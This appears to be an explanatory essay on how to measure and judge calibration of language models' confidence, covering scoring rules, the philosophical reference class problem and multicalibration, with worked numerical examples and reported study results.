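# Who Chooses the Reference Class When Judging an AI's Confidence

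## What it means for an AI's confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the forecast events happen. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days and it rains on about thirty of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that value. The idea comes from meteorology. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score for weather forecasts given as percentages, and *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) worked out the theory of checking such forecasts against long-run frequencies. Researchers now apply the idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The event is then usually that the model's answer is right.

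A user who knows only that a model gets 90% of questions right still has to decide whether to trust a particular answer. A confidence for that answer, meaning the probability that it is correct, would help if it were reliable. Calibration is the usual test of that reliability, and it requires a confidence for every answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right.

### Where the number comes from

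A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, given the text before it. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. The model computes the token probabilities whenever it generates an answer, but companies that sell access to their models often withhold them.

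The alternative is to ask the model to give a percentage with its answer, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Some methods combine the two approaches. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that starts the model's confidence statement at "0." and reads the probability of each of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 7 counts as 0.75. If the digit 7 has probability 0.6 and the digit 8 has 0.4, the method records the weighted average, 0.79, while the text would most likely show 0.7.

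A researcher can also measure confidence by asking the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks tokens. If seven of the replies agree, the confidence is 0.7. But a model that gives the same false date all ten times scores 1.0. Verbalized confidence may have the same problem. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence tracked accuracy. In other domains it tracked how concentrated the model's answers were, so this kind of training may do little to flag errors that a model makes consistently.

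Confidence signals for the same answer can differ widely. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They held each answer, its verbalized confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The bare-question score was below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while the original-prompt score was above it in all 20. The same model, giving the same answers, can therefore appear underconfident or overconfident depending on the text that precedes the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, also found that adding worked examples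 to a prompt first worsened calibration and then improved it. A calibration figure therefore describes a model together with a signal and a prompt, and it means little unless the signal and prompt are reported.

### Calibration and discrimination

To check calibration, a researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and calculates the share of correct answers in each bin. Plotting that share against the bin's average confidence gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

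In 1950, Brier published an early check of calibration, a table of 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain below 20%, and half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, but the high ones were much too high.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. With N answers in total and n_b of them in bin b,

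ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |average confidence in b − share right in b|

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be zero, its best possible value, even when stated confidence doesn't match accuracy, because errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at 60% and 80% confidence, and gets 80% of the first group and 60% of the second right. If one wide bin holds both groups, its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so ECE is zero. Putting each group in its own bin gives an ECE of 0.20.

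A forecaster can also reach zero calibration error without knowing anything about individual cases. Someone who always states the base rate, which is the share of cases in a group in which the event happens, is automatically calibrated. *Calibeating* (2022) uses a standard example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Over time both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella.

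The 50% forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The usual measure of discrimination for language models is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means a perfect ordering. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding ten points to every one would leave it unchanged.

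Two older scores respond to calibration and discrimination together. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not. The Brier score for one answer is

(p − y)²

and researchers average it over all the answers, with lower being better. (Brier's own version added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The form in use now runs from 0 to 1.) In the odd-and-even weather, the perfect forecaster averages 0 and the constant one 0.25. The log score is

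ln p if the answer was right, ln(1 − p) if it was wrong

and here higher is better, with 0 the maximum. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability it actually believes. They differ in what they charge for a confident mistake. A wrong answer stated at 90% costs 0.81 under the Brier score, and at 99% it costs 0.98, which is not much more. The log score goes from −2.30 to −4.61 over the same step, and for a wrong answer stated at 100% it is minus infinity.

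### Two hundred claims

Suppose a model makes 200 claims, half about medicine and half about law, each with 70% confidence. If 140 of them turn out to be true, the model is calibrated across the full set, because 140 is 70% of 200.

| Group | Claims | Stated | True | Stated minus true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 70% | 140 (70%) | 0 points | 0.21 |
| Medical | 100 | 70% | 85 (85%) | −15 points | 0.15 |
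| Legal | 100 | 70% | 55 (55%) | +15 points | 0.27 |

The model is underconfident by 15 points about medicine and overconfident by 15 points about law, though none of its forecasts have changed. All three rows are arithmetically correct, but arithmetic can't determine which one to report. A law firm has good reason to care only about the bottom row. Someone therefore has to choose the reference class, which is the group of cases whose frequency is used to set or judge a probability.

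The Brier score does not solve this problem. The two groups' scores average 0.21, the same as the overall score, so the overall score doesn't show that the errors run in opposite directions. A model that could tell the groups apart, and stated 85% for the medical claims and 55% for the legal ones, would get a better score of about 0.19.

Real models show the same pattern. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling particular words from well-known books. It was slightly underconfident on questions whose answers no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

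If we keep splitting a reference class until each claim stands alone, calibration stops meaning anything. A single claim stated at 70% is either true, which makes the model 30 points underconfident, or false, which makes it 70 points overconfident, so only claims stated at 0% or 100% could pass. *The calibration question*, a 1984 philosophy paper, treats calibration as a property of an assessor's whole body of opinion rather than of an opinion about one event. A calibration check can't show whether 70% was the right number for one claim about a drug dose without using other claims.

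Calibration is hard to judge from a small group of claims, not only from a single one. If each of the 100 legal claims had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the share that were true would typically be within about 5 points of 70%, so a 15-point gap would be hard to attribute to luck. With only 20 claims, the share would typically be within about 10 points, and a 15-point gap would not be unusual.

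A checker may not choose which cases to include by looking at their outcomes. Dawid allowed a checker to test a forecaster on almost any set of days, provided that the decision to include a day did not depend on whether it rained that day. A forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must expect to be calibrated, in the long run, on every set chosen that way. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) points out that the forecaster who always says 50% in the alternating weather fails on the odd days alone, because it rains on all of them. But if the checker can look at the outcomes first, selecting only the dry days will make any forecaster who gave rain a chance on those days look overconfident.

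*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that, across models from six laboratories, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a stated confidence of 80 or above. This figure alone does not show poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% confidence would have all of its wrong answers in that range. The same study gives better evidence by comparing confidence with accuracy within bands. When models stated 90 to 100% confidence, they were right far less often than that.

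### Three choices behind a score

Anyone who publishes a calibration figure has chosen which cases to group, how heavily to penalize errors, and what to count as a right answer. Often, nobody publishes one. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed public reports for releases in nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration results, although OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included them. Their review was illustrative, not exhaustive, and they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

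In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, independent researchers Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses differential equations to study curved spaces. They told it to include only problems it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions, and to state a probability for each. The model then tried to solve them. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average confidence was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%.

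| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

Solving nine research problems is a remarkable result in itself. As forecasts, though, the probabilities were far too high in every band.

The researchers cut the list from 100 problems to 87, removing eight that had solutions before the model gave its probabilities and five whose statements were defective. This lowered the success rate from 13% to 10.3%, a small change compared with the gap of about 50 points between the model's confidence and its success rate. Letting the model pick the problems was a larger choice. It does not excuse the result, since a model calibrated at every level of confidence would stay calibrated on problems it rated above 50%.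 But it does mean that the study does not test the model's lower probabilities or its calibration in other parts of mathematics.

How to weight the errors matters more here. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by saying 50% every time. The AUROC was a respectable 0.714. A mathematician wondering whether to believe an "80%" should look at the ECE and be wary. A mathematician deciding which conjectures to try first with a fixed amount of compute has reason to prefer the AUROC, because the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had put at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

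The results also depend on what counts as a correct answer. Two of the model's answers exploited conditions missing from the list's problem statements. They correctly answered the questions as written but were useless for the questions mathematicians had meant to ask. Khaitan and colleagues counted them as failures. On the 92 problems still open when the model gave its probabilities, accepting those two answers gives 11 successes and an AUROC of 0.660, while rejecting them gives 9 successes and an AUROC of 0.718. "Not solved" here means not solved by the model in a campaign that ended on 1 September 2026 and had no fixed budget, whereas the model's forecasts concerned one or two sessions.

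Easier questions have the same problem. Kim and Kang normally marked an answer right if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. When they required an exact match instead, accuracy on the same answers fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 15 combinations of model and question set.

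## The reference class problem: one case, many frequencies

Suppose, as in the earlier example, 85% of a language model's past medical claims and 55% of its past legal claims were true. The model now makes a claim about a drug dose in a malpractice suit, so the claim is both medical and legal. Anyone who wants to judge it by the model's record has to decide which part of the record to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, the outcome is more frequent in some than in others, and the right class to use can't be determined from the frequencies alone.

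The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Venn thought of probability as frequency in a long series of cases, and he saw that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both could be true, yet they support opposite advice for John Smith, an Englishman with consumption whose doctor must decide whether to send him there.

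Hans Reichenbach named the problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, extended it to any proposition whose probability depends on how someone classifies it. In the simplest version, a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one. If a probability is just a frequency, then the case has at least two probabilities.

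### Alfred at the rodeo

A standard example goes back to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who in 1977 imagined a rodeo that many spectators had entered without paying. Bolinger's version, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, has 500 spectators, 25 of whom paid, so it is 95% likely that a spectator named Alfred did not pay. A more detailed version has 1,000 spectators, 10 of whom paid. Some are former Boy Scouts and some are Canadians, and Alfred is the only one who is both.

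| Class | Members | Paid | Share who did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spectators | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Former scouts | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| Canadian former scouts | 1 (Alfred) | unknown | 0% or 100% |

Alfred must have paid, although philosophers use this case to illustrate a question that the evidence leaves open. If he had not paid, nine other scouts and two other Canadians would have. Nobody but Alfred is in both groups, so that would make 11 people, and only 10 paid. The chance that he did not pay is therefore zero. None of the three frequencies is zero, so picking one class would not give this answer, but combining the counts does.

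To get a real conflict, suppose 20 people paid instead of 10. Now Alfred may or may not have paid, and the shares who did not pay are 98%, 10% and 33%.

### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer that knows a customer's age and knows he has tuberculosis should use the death rate among people of that age with tuberculosis, not among everyone of that age.

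This works well when each class sits inside the last, but "reliable" doesn't specify how large a class must be. If a class needs at least 100 members, the only candidate for Alfred is the whole crowd, and the answer is 98%. If ten members are enough, the answer is the scouts' 10%. If three are enough, the scouts and the Canadians both qualify, and neither class contains the other. Reichenbach thought that one should then draw no conclusion before collecting statistics on people who belong to both classes, but Alfred is the only such person at the rodeo.

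Narrow classes also give rough estimates. If the ten scouts and three Canadians were samples from larger groups, the typical sampling error would be about 9 percentage points for the scouts and 27 for the Canadians. So people often have to choose between a precise figure for a wide class and a vague one for a narrow class. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, argues that they can often avoid this choice by using the precise frequency in the wide class to reach a precise estimate for the narrow one. That helps when only one wide class is relevant to the narrow one, but Alfred's class is part of both the scouts and the Canadians, whose frequencies give different estimates.

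In the 1970s the American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous for an outcome if no relevant way of dividing it changes how frequent the outcome is. The crowd at the rodeo is not homogeneous, because 10% of the scouts did not pay, compared with 99% of everyone else. Dividing the crowd by eye colour would presumably make no difference, so Salmon's rule would ignore eye colour. This improves on Reichenbach's rule, which gives no reason to leave out irrelevant details.

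But almost any division changes the frequency in a small group. Say the ten scouts sit in a row. The one who did not pay sits in one half of the row, so non-payment is 20% in that half and 0% in the other. Salmon could reply that this coincidence would disappear in a long enough series of scouts, but nobody has such a series. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that nobody with finite data and computation can verify a requirement that covers every possible division of the data. If determinism were true, enough detail would separate the payers from the non-payers in any mixed class, so only classes with a frequency of 0% or 100% would be homogeneous.

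The American philosopher Henry Kyburg worked out rules for choosing between classes that conflict. He gave each class an interval instead of a single frequency, to allow for sampling error, and said that two intervals conflict when neither lies inside the other. In a conflict, a narrower class overrides a wider one that contains it, and statistics on several variables together override statistics on fewer. When one interval lies inside the other, Kyburg used the more precise one. For example, if a narrow class gives 10–60% and the wider class around it gives 29–31%, he would use the wider class. If conflicts remain after these rules are applied, the answer is an interval that covers all the remaining intervals.

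For Alfred, the frequencies for scouts and for Canadians both override the frequency for the crowd, but neither overrides the other, so the answer is the interval from 10% to 33%. That reports the conflict accurately, but it doesn't help someone whose decision depends on whether the chance is above 20%. The interval also may not contain the right answer. Scouts and Canadians may each tend to pay, and Canadian scouts may be more scrupulous than either group. With the original numbers, the right answer was zero. Kyburg could say that the counting argument supplies a frequency for the narrowest class, which then overrides the rest. That is fair, but it relies on the counting argument, rather than the rules for conflicts, to solve the problem.

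Courts have faced this problem in sentencing. In December 1991, officers at New York's Kennedy airport arrested Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian man smuggling heroin. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, when nobody had caught him. Prosecutors offered statistics on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the same period. But Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on toll collectors would have been zero.

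In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng suggested that a court should compare only the classes the two sides put forward, using statistical criteria that reward a close fit to past data and penalize needless detail. A judge can apply this method consistently, but the result will depend on which classes the lawyers propose.

### Hájek's argument that the problem is everyone's

Critics have mostly used the reference class problem against frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues that the rival views face it too. His argument goes roughly like this:

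1. A theory of probability should explain why probabilities are a good guide to what to believe and do.
2. It can do so only by connecting probabilities to something that constrains them, such as frequencies, symmetries, evidence or physical set-ups.
3. Each of these connections gives an event a probability only under some description, and different true descriptions give different probabilities.
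4. A theory can escape by giving up the connection, but then it no longer explains why anyone should follow the probabilities. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories.
5. So every theory that does explain it has a reference class problem.

Hájek defends the third premise one theory at a time. The classical theory, which goes back to Laplace, defines probability as the number of favourable outcomes divided by the number of equally possible ones, so someone has to list the outcomes. In Dawid's example of tossing two coins, the probability of two heads is 1/3 if the list is "no heads, one head, two heads", but 1/4 if the list also takes account of order. Experience supports 1/4, but the classical theory provides no way to choose between the lists.

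Logical theories, such as Rudolf Carnap's, treat probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. That degree changes with the evidence and, in Carnap's systems, with the language used to state it. Propensity theories treat probability as a physical tendency, such as a coin's tendency to land heads. If the tendency belongs to a repeatable type of set-up, someone has to choose which features define the type. If it belongs to one toss in all its detail, no one has to make that choice, but no one can measure the tendency by repeating the toss.

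Bayesians take a probability to be someone's degree of belief. If beliefs only have to obey the laws of probability, a person can assign any probability, such as 98% or 10%, to Alfred's not having paid. This avoids the reference class problem but gives nobody else a reason to trust the number. Many Bayesians also require beliefs to match known frequencies, so they have to say which frequencies to use.

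A Bayesian could object that the fourth premise offers a false choice. Someone who already has beliefs about how scouting and nationality jointly affect honesty can use everything known about Alfred to reach a single number without choosing a class. But that number then depends on the prior beliefs instead of on the choice of class. Two people with different views about Canadian scouts will get different numbers from the same counts, and there are no other Canadian scouts to show which of them is wrong.

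*The propensity theory* (2007) disputes the third premise, at least for propensities. It restates the theory using decision theory and Judea Pearl's work on causality, and claims that this solves the problem. A causal approach is appealing because it selects the features that affect the outcome, whether or not anyone has recorded them. It is much less useful when nobody knows the causes, as in the rodeo example, where nobody knows why the scouts paid.

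Hájek separates two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version is whether there is one true probability that Alfred did not pay, and the epistemic version is which probability someone should use for him.

He thinks the metaphysical version goes away once we treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as

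P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek treats conditional probability as basic, rather than defining it from unconditional probabilities. On his view, John Smith has one probability of living to 61 given that he is an Englishman of 50 with consumption, and another given only that he is English, but he has no unconditional probability of living to 61. The two probabilities are consistent, just as a passenger can have one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Hájek also has a separate reason for starting with conditional probability. The textbook formula, P(A|B) = P(A and B)/P(B), fails when P(B) is zero or has no value. For example, the probability of heads given that someone tosses a fair coin is 1/2, even if there is no fact about how likely anyone is to toss it.

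Höltgen (2026) replies in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that naming the condition does not determine a single number, because different mortality tables can give different figures for Englishmen of 50 with consumption. Hájek's defenders could answer that the tables are estimates of one conditional probability, and that at least one is inaccurate. But tables from different decades might each be accurate about the people they cover, in which case choosing a table would mean choosing a reference class.

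Hájek concedes that the epistemic version of the problem remains. An insurer has to charge John Smith one premium, and a list of conditional probabilities doesn't determine which probability to base it on. Conditioning on everything the insurer knows about him, which is the natural advice, leads back to a class with one member.

### Do individual risks exist?

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the number to the website of a genetic testing company, which gave a risk of up to 87% by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. So the number was apparently a frequency in a group, and Dawid asks whether it was also Jolie's own risk.

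Dawid calls the value that the frequency would settle on as we matched people on more and more characteristics "deep" risk. He sees no reason to expect such a value to exist, and the evidence would be hard to collect, because the matching group shrinks until only one person is left. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might make the probability 0 or 1.

Bayesians have a more careful way to get from groups to individuals. Suppose an examiner knows nothing that distinguishes one student from another, so shuffling their names would leave the examiner's probabilities unchanged. Statisticians call the students exchangeable. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, in a long enough exchangeable series, someone who learns the overall frequency should use it as the probability for each member. The students can differ in ability, as long as the examiner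 can't tell them apart.

This still leaves a choice of group. In Dawid's example, a student named Karl is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose 40% of the other students fail statistics, and Karl fails 10% of his other exams. An examiner who cannot tell the students apart can put Karl's risk of failing at 40%, and an examiner who cannot tell the exams apart can put it at 10%. The same examiner could be in both positions. A better estimate would combine Karl's ability with the exam's difficulty, and Dawid says that a mathematical method for this exists but is very hard to apply. Someone judging an AI's answer can likewise look at how often this model is wrong on other questions or how often other models are wrong on this one.

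More data about a group doesn't reveal an individual's risk either. In a dispute about tools that predict violent reoffending, Hart and colleagues argued in 2007 that predictions about individuals have much wider margins of error than predictions about groups. They illustrated this with a card game that the player wins 75% of the time. Their 95% confidence interval for the player's win rate was 74–76% over 10,000 deals and 12–99% for a single deal. Dawid objects that the win rate on a single deal can only be 0% or 100%, which no interval of this kind describes. His 2015 paper with Peter Imrey, *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, distinguishes between a group's risk, its members' individual risks and their actual outcomes. A larger sample narrows the margin of error on the group's risk, but it does not show how much its members' risks differ.

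Dawid then tries the opposite direction, and starts from the forecasts for individuals. Suppose that two forecasters have the same information, and each is calibrated on every set of cases that someone could pick out using that information alone. Dawid proved that their forecasts must get closer and closer together as the cases accumulate. Nobody has to choose one class, because the forecasters have to pass on all of them. (Multicalibration, a later and more practical idea, requires this only for a chosen collection of groups.)

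This result is striking, but we can learn little about Alfred from it. It holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change the numbers for Alfred, or for any finite number of people, and still pass. No forecasting method is guaranteed to pass whatever happens. The right forecasts also depend on the information used, so adding a variable will generally change them. Dawid says nobody should judge his forecasts by how close they come to the objective individual risks, because "there are no such things".

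Dawid doesn't conclude that we should stop making forecasts about individuals. In parole cases, he would judge a forecaster by their record on many prisoners. He also suggests that forecasters might choose to use only a few characteristics, perhaps ones listed in a statute, in which case the legislature would have chosen the reference class. The forecasts would fit each prisoner less closely but would be much easier to check.

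### Choosing a method by its purpose

Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a prediction method. Someone first makes an abstraction of the situation, keeping some features and dropping the rest. A predictor, which is a mathematical function, then turns the abstraction into a number. For Alfred, the abstraction might be "former scout" and the predictor a look-up table. Games of chance work the same way. We assign equal probabilities to the numbers on a roulette wheel because we ignore everything except its symmetry. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took a device into casinos that used more information and predicted better. For Höltgen, 87% was indeed Jolie's risk, as long as we remember that it depended on a model.

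If there are no true probabilities to find, we need another reason to prefer one method over another. Höltgen argues that a method should be calibrated on the sets of cases we care about, meaning that its probabilities for each set add up to the number of events that happen in it. These are the sets in which every event has the same utility, or value to the person deciding.

Höltgen uses the example of an umbrella. Carrying one costs 1 point on a dry day and nothing on a wet day. Going without costs 3 points on a wet day and nothing on a dry day. If the probability of rain is p, the expected cost is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is worthwhile when p is above 25%. Over ten days with a 20% forecast and ten with a 60% forecast, someone who carries the umbrella only on the second ten expects to lose 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 10 points. If the forecasts are calibrated,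 it rains on two of the first ten days and six of the second ten. The actual loss is 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10 points, no matter which days in each group are wet.

The general result is as follows. Write p and y for the probability and the outcome, as before, and let u(1) and u(0) be the utilities when the event happens and when it does not. Suppose the probabilities are calibrated on every set of cases with the same u(1) and on every set with the same u(0). Then, adding over all cases,

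Σ [y × u(1) + (1 − y) × u(0)] = Σ [p × u(1) + (1 − p) × u(0)]

The left side is the utility the person actually gets, and the right side is the utility she expected. The proof groups the cases by utility. All the events in a group have the same utility, so only their number matters, and calibration ensures that the expected number matches the actual number. If the condition holds for two policies, the one with the higher expected total will actually do better.

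Forecasts can be calibrated overall and still give someone the wrong expected loss. Suppose the forecast is a 10% chance of rain on each of ten weekdays and ten weekend days, and it rains on two of the twenty. A walker without an umbrella loses 3 points on a wet weekday and 6 on a wet weekend day, when she is outside for longer. She leaves her umbrella at home every day. The forecasts imply one wet day of each kind, so she expects to lose 3 + 6 = 9 points. If both wet days fall on weekends she loses 12, and if both are weekdays she loses 6. The forecasts are calibrated over the twenty days, but she needed them to be calibrated on weekdays and weekends separately.

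The sets also depend on which policies she wants to compare. If 20 of the rodeo's 1,000 spectators paid, the organizers could sue everyone and be right 980 times. To decide whether to spare the scouts, they need the frequency of nonpayment among scouts. Sparing them would prevent nine wrongful suits and one justified one. Comparing finer policies requires calibration on finer sets. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a million combinations, and Höltgen points out that a guarantee covering every combination would require perfect foresight.

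Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a method likely to be calibrated on the sets they care about. This is a good answer for someone who makes many similar decisions and knows how bad each mistake would be. It replaces the question of which class is correct with the question of which mistakes are equally bad, which people can often answer.

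But they also need a reason to believe the promise. Under Höltgen's sampling result, if a method's probabilities are too high by 20 points on average over a large population of cases, no more than about 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 5 points. A good record is therefore evidence that the method is calibrated on the rest of the population. But someone still has to decide what the population is and whether the past cases are a fair sample of it, so the reference class problem returns when people start asking a language model a new kind of question.

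One-off decisions are harder still. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for across only a few grave choices, such as a treatment for breast cancer. Bolinger argues that a court should not hold Alfred liable on a 95% frequency alone, because the evidence we need before treating something as settled depends on the harm we would do by being wrong. She also thinks the kind of evidence matters. If a bus injures someone, a court may rely on a witness who is 80% reliable, but not on the fact that one company owns 90% of the town's buses.

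Höltgen's sets also depend on whose utility we count. Bolinger discusses a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin gave at the Cosmos Club, where a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Nearly all the other black men there were uniformed attendants, but Franklin was a member and wore a suit. Mistaking any member for an attendant would have caused the woman a moment's embarrassment, so by her utilities all the members belonged in one set. But black Americans face this mistake repeatedly, and Bolinger argues that the repetition makes each instance a greater wrong. If we count the harm to Franklin, he belongs in a different set from the white members, and we should check the error rate in that set.

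The same applies to a chatbot. The company behind it may treat all wrong answers as equally bad, while a patient who asks about drug doses does not. Höltgen's theorem holds for both, but it doesn't determine whose weighting of errors the company should use.

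## Calibration within many groups at once

We can require a model's probabilities to be calibrated on many reference classes at once, instead of choosing one class for each claim. A claim about a drug dose in a malpractice suit then counts as both a medical claim and a legal claim, and the model has to be calibrated on both classes. *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) defines this requirement precisely and shows how to meet it.

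Their main concern was fairness, because errors that cancel out overall, as in the medical and legal example, can still harm particular groups. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which showed that the calibration error of a system for identifying high-risk patients differed by race. If a hospital offers extra care to everyone above a certain score, such errors can give some groups less access to care than others.

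To define multicalibration, we first choose a collection of groups, which may overlap. A model is multicalibrated on that collection if, in every group and for every probability v that it states there,

share of events among the group's cases stated at v ≈ v

This is ordinary calibration, applied within each group. A weaker requirement, called multiaccuracy, is only that each group's average probability match the share of its events that happen. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, find that name confusing, because a forecaster can be multiaccurate and wrong about everything. If half the events in each group happen, a forecaster who gives 0% to every event that happens and 100% to every event that doesn't is still multiaccurate.

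### Repairing forecasts group by group

The method starts with any set of forecasts and a sample of cases with known outcomes. In its simplest form, which aims only at the group averages, it works like this:

1. In each group, compare the average stated probability with the share of events.
2. If every gap is small enough, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick a group with a large gap and shift all of its probabilities by that gap.
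4. Go back to step 1, because a repair to one group can disturb the groups that overlap with it.

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to each of 200 claims. Fifty are only medical, 50 are only legal, 50 are both and 50 are neither. As in the earlier example, 85 of the 100 medical claims and 55 of the 100 legal ones are true, but now the two groups overlap. The claims that are neither stay at 70%, and 70% of them are true.

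| Repair | Purely medical | Both | Purely legal | Brier score, all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.220 |
| Raise medical by 15 points | 85% | 85% | 70% | 0.209 |
| Lower legal by 22.5 | 85% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 0.183 |
| Raise medical by 11.3 | 96.3% | 73.8% | 47.5% | 0.177 |
| Lower legal by 5.6 | 96.3% | 68.1% | 41.9% | 0.176 |
| *Share actually true* | *90%* | *80%* | *30%* | |

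The first repair makes the legal gap worse, but from then on each gap is half the size of the previous one. If we continue, the probabilities settle at 100%, 70% and 40%. Both groups are then right on average, but each of the three kinds of claim is off by 10 points. For example, the model gives purely medical claims a probability of 100%, when only 90% of them are true. Full multicalibration would rule this out, because it requires each stated value to be right within each group. To achieve it, we also repair each combination of a group and a stated value.

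Every repair improves the Brier score by an amount we can calculate. When we raise a probability p by d, the squared error for that case falls by

(p − y)² − (p + d − y)² = 2d(y − p) − d²

The average of y − p over the group is the gap d itself, so the average improvement in the group is 2d² − d² = d². If the group contains a share m of all cases, the overall Brier score falls by

m × d²

The first repair in the table covers half the claims and has a gap of 0.15, so it lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.15², or about 0.011.

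The process has to stop because each repair lowers the Brier score by some minimum amount, and the score can't go below zero. If we repair only gaps of more than 5 percentage points in groups with at least 10% of the cases, that minimum is 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. Starting from a score of 0.22, there can be at most 880 repairs. In practice there are usually far fewer, since the early gaps tend to be larger.

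### Multicalibrating a language model's confidence

We can apply these repairs to a language model's confidence without changing the model. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, did this for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They began with an initial score for the chance that each answer was right, then corrected the scores on groups based on the question's topic and on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. To form the second kind of group, they had another language model read this reasoning and answer set questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

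Correcting confidence by topic can still leave large errors within a topic. After this correction, the answers about computer security with a confidence of 70–80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest, though average confidence was about 76% in both subgroups. Judging from the percentages, the subgroups had only 34 and 53 answers, and the researchers picked this case as an illustration, so the usual gap may well be smaller.

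The results on four standard question sets are better evidence. These are Brier scores on answers that the researchers had not used to make the corrections:

| Groups used for correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
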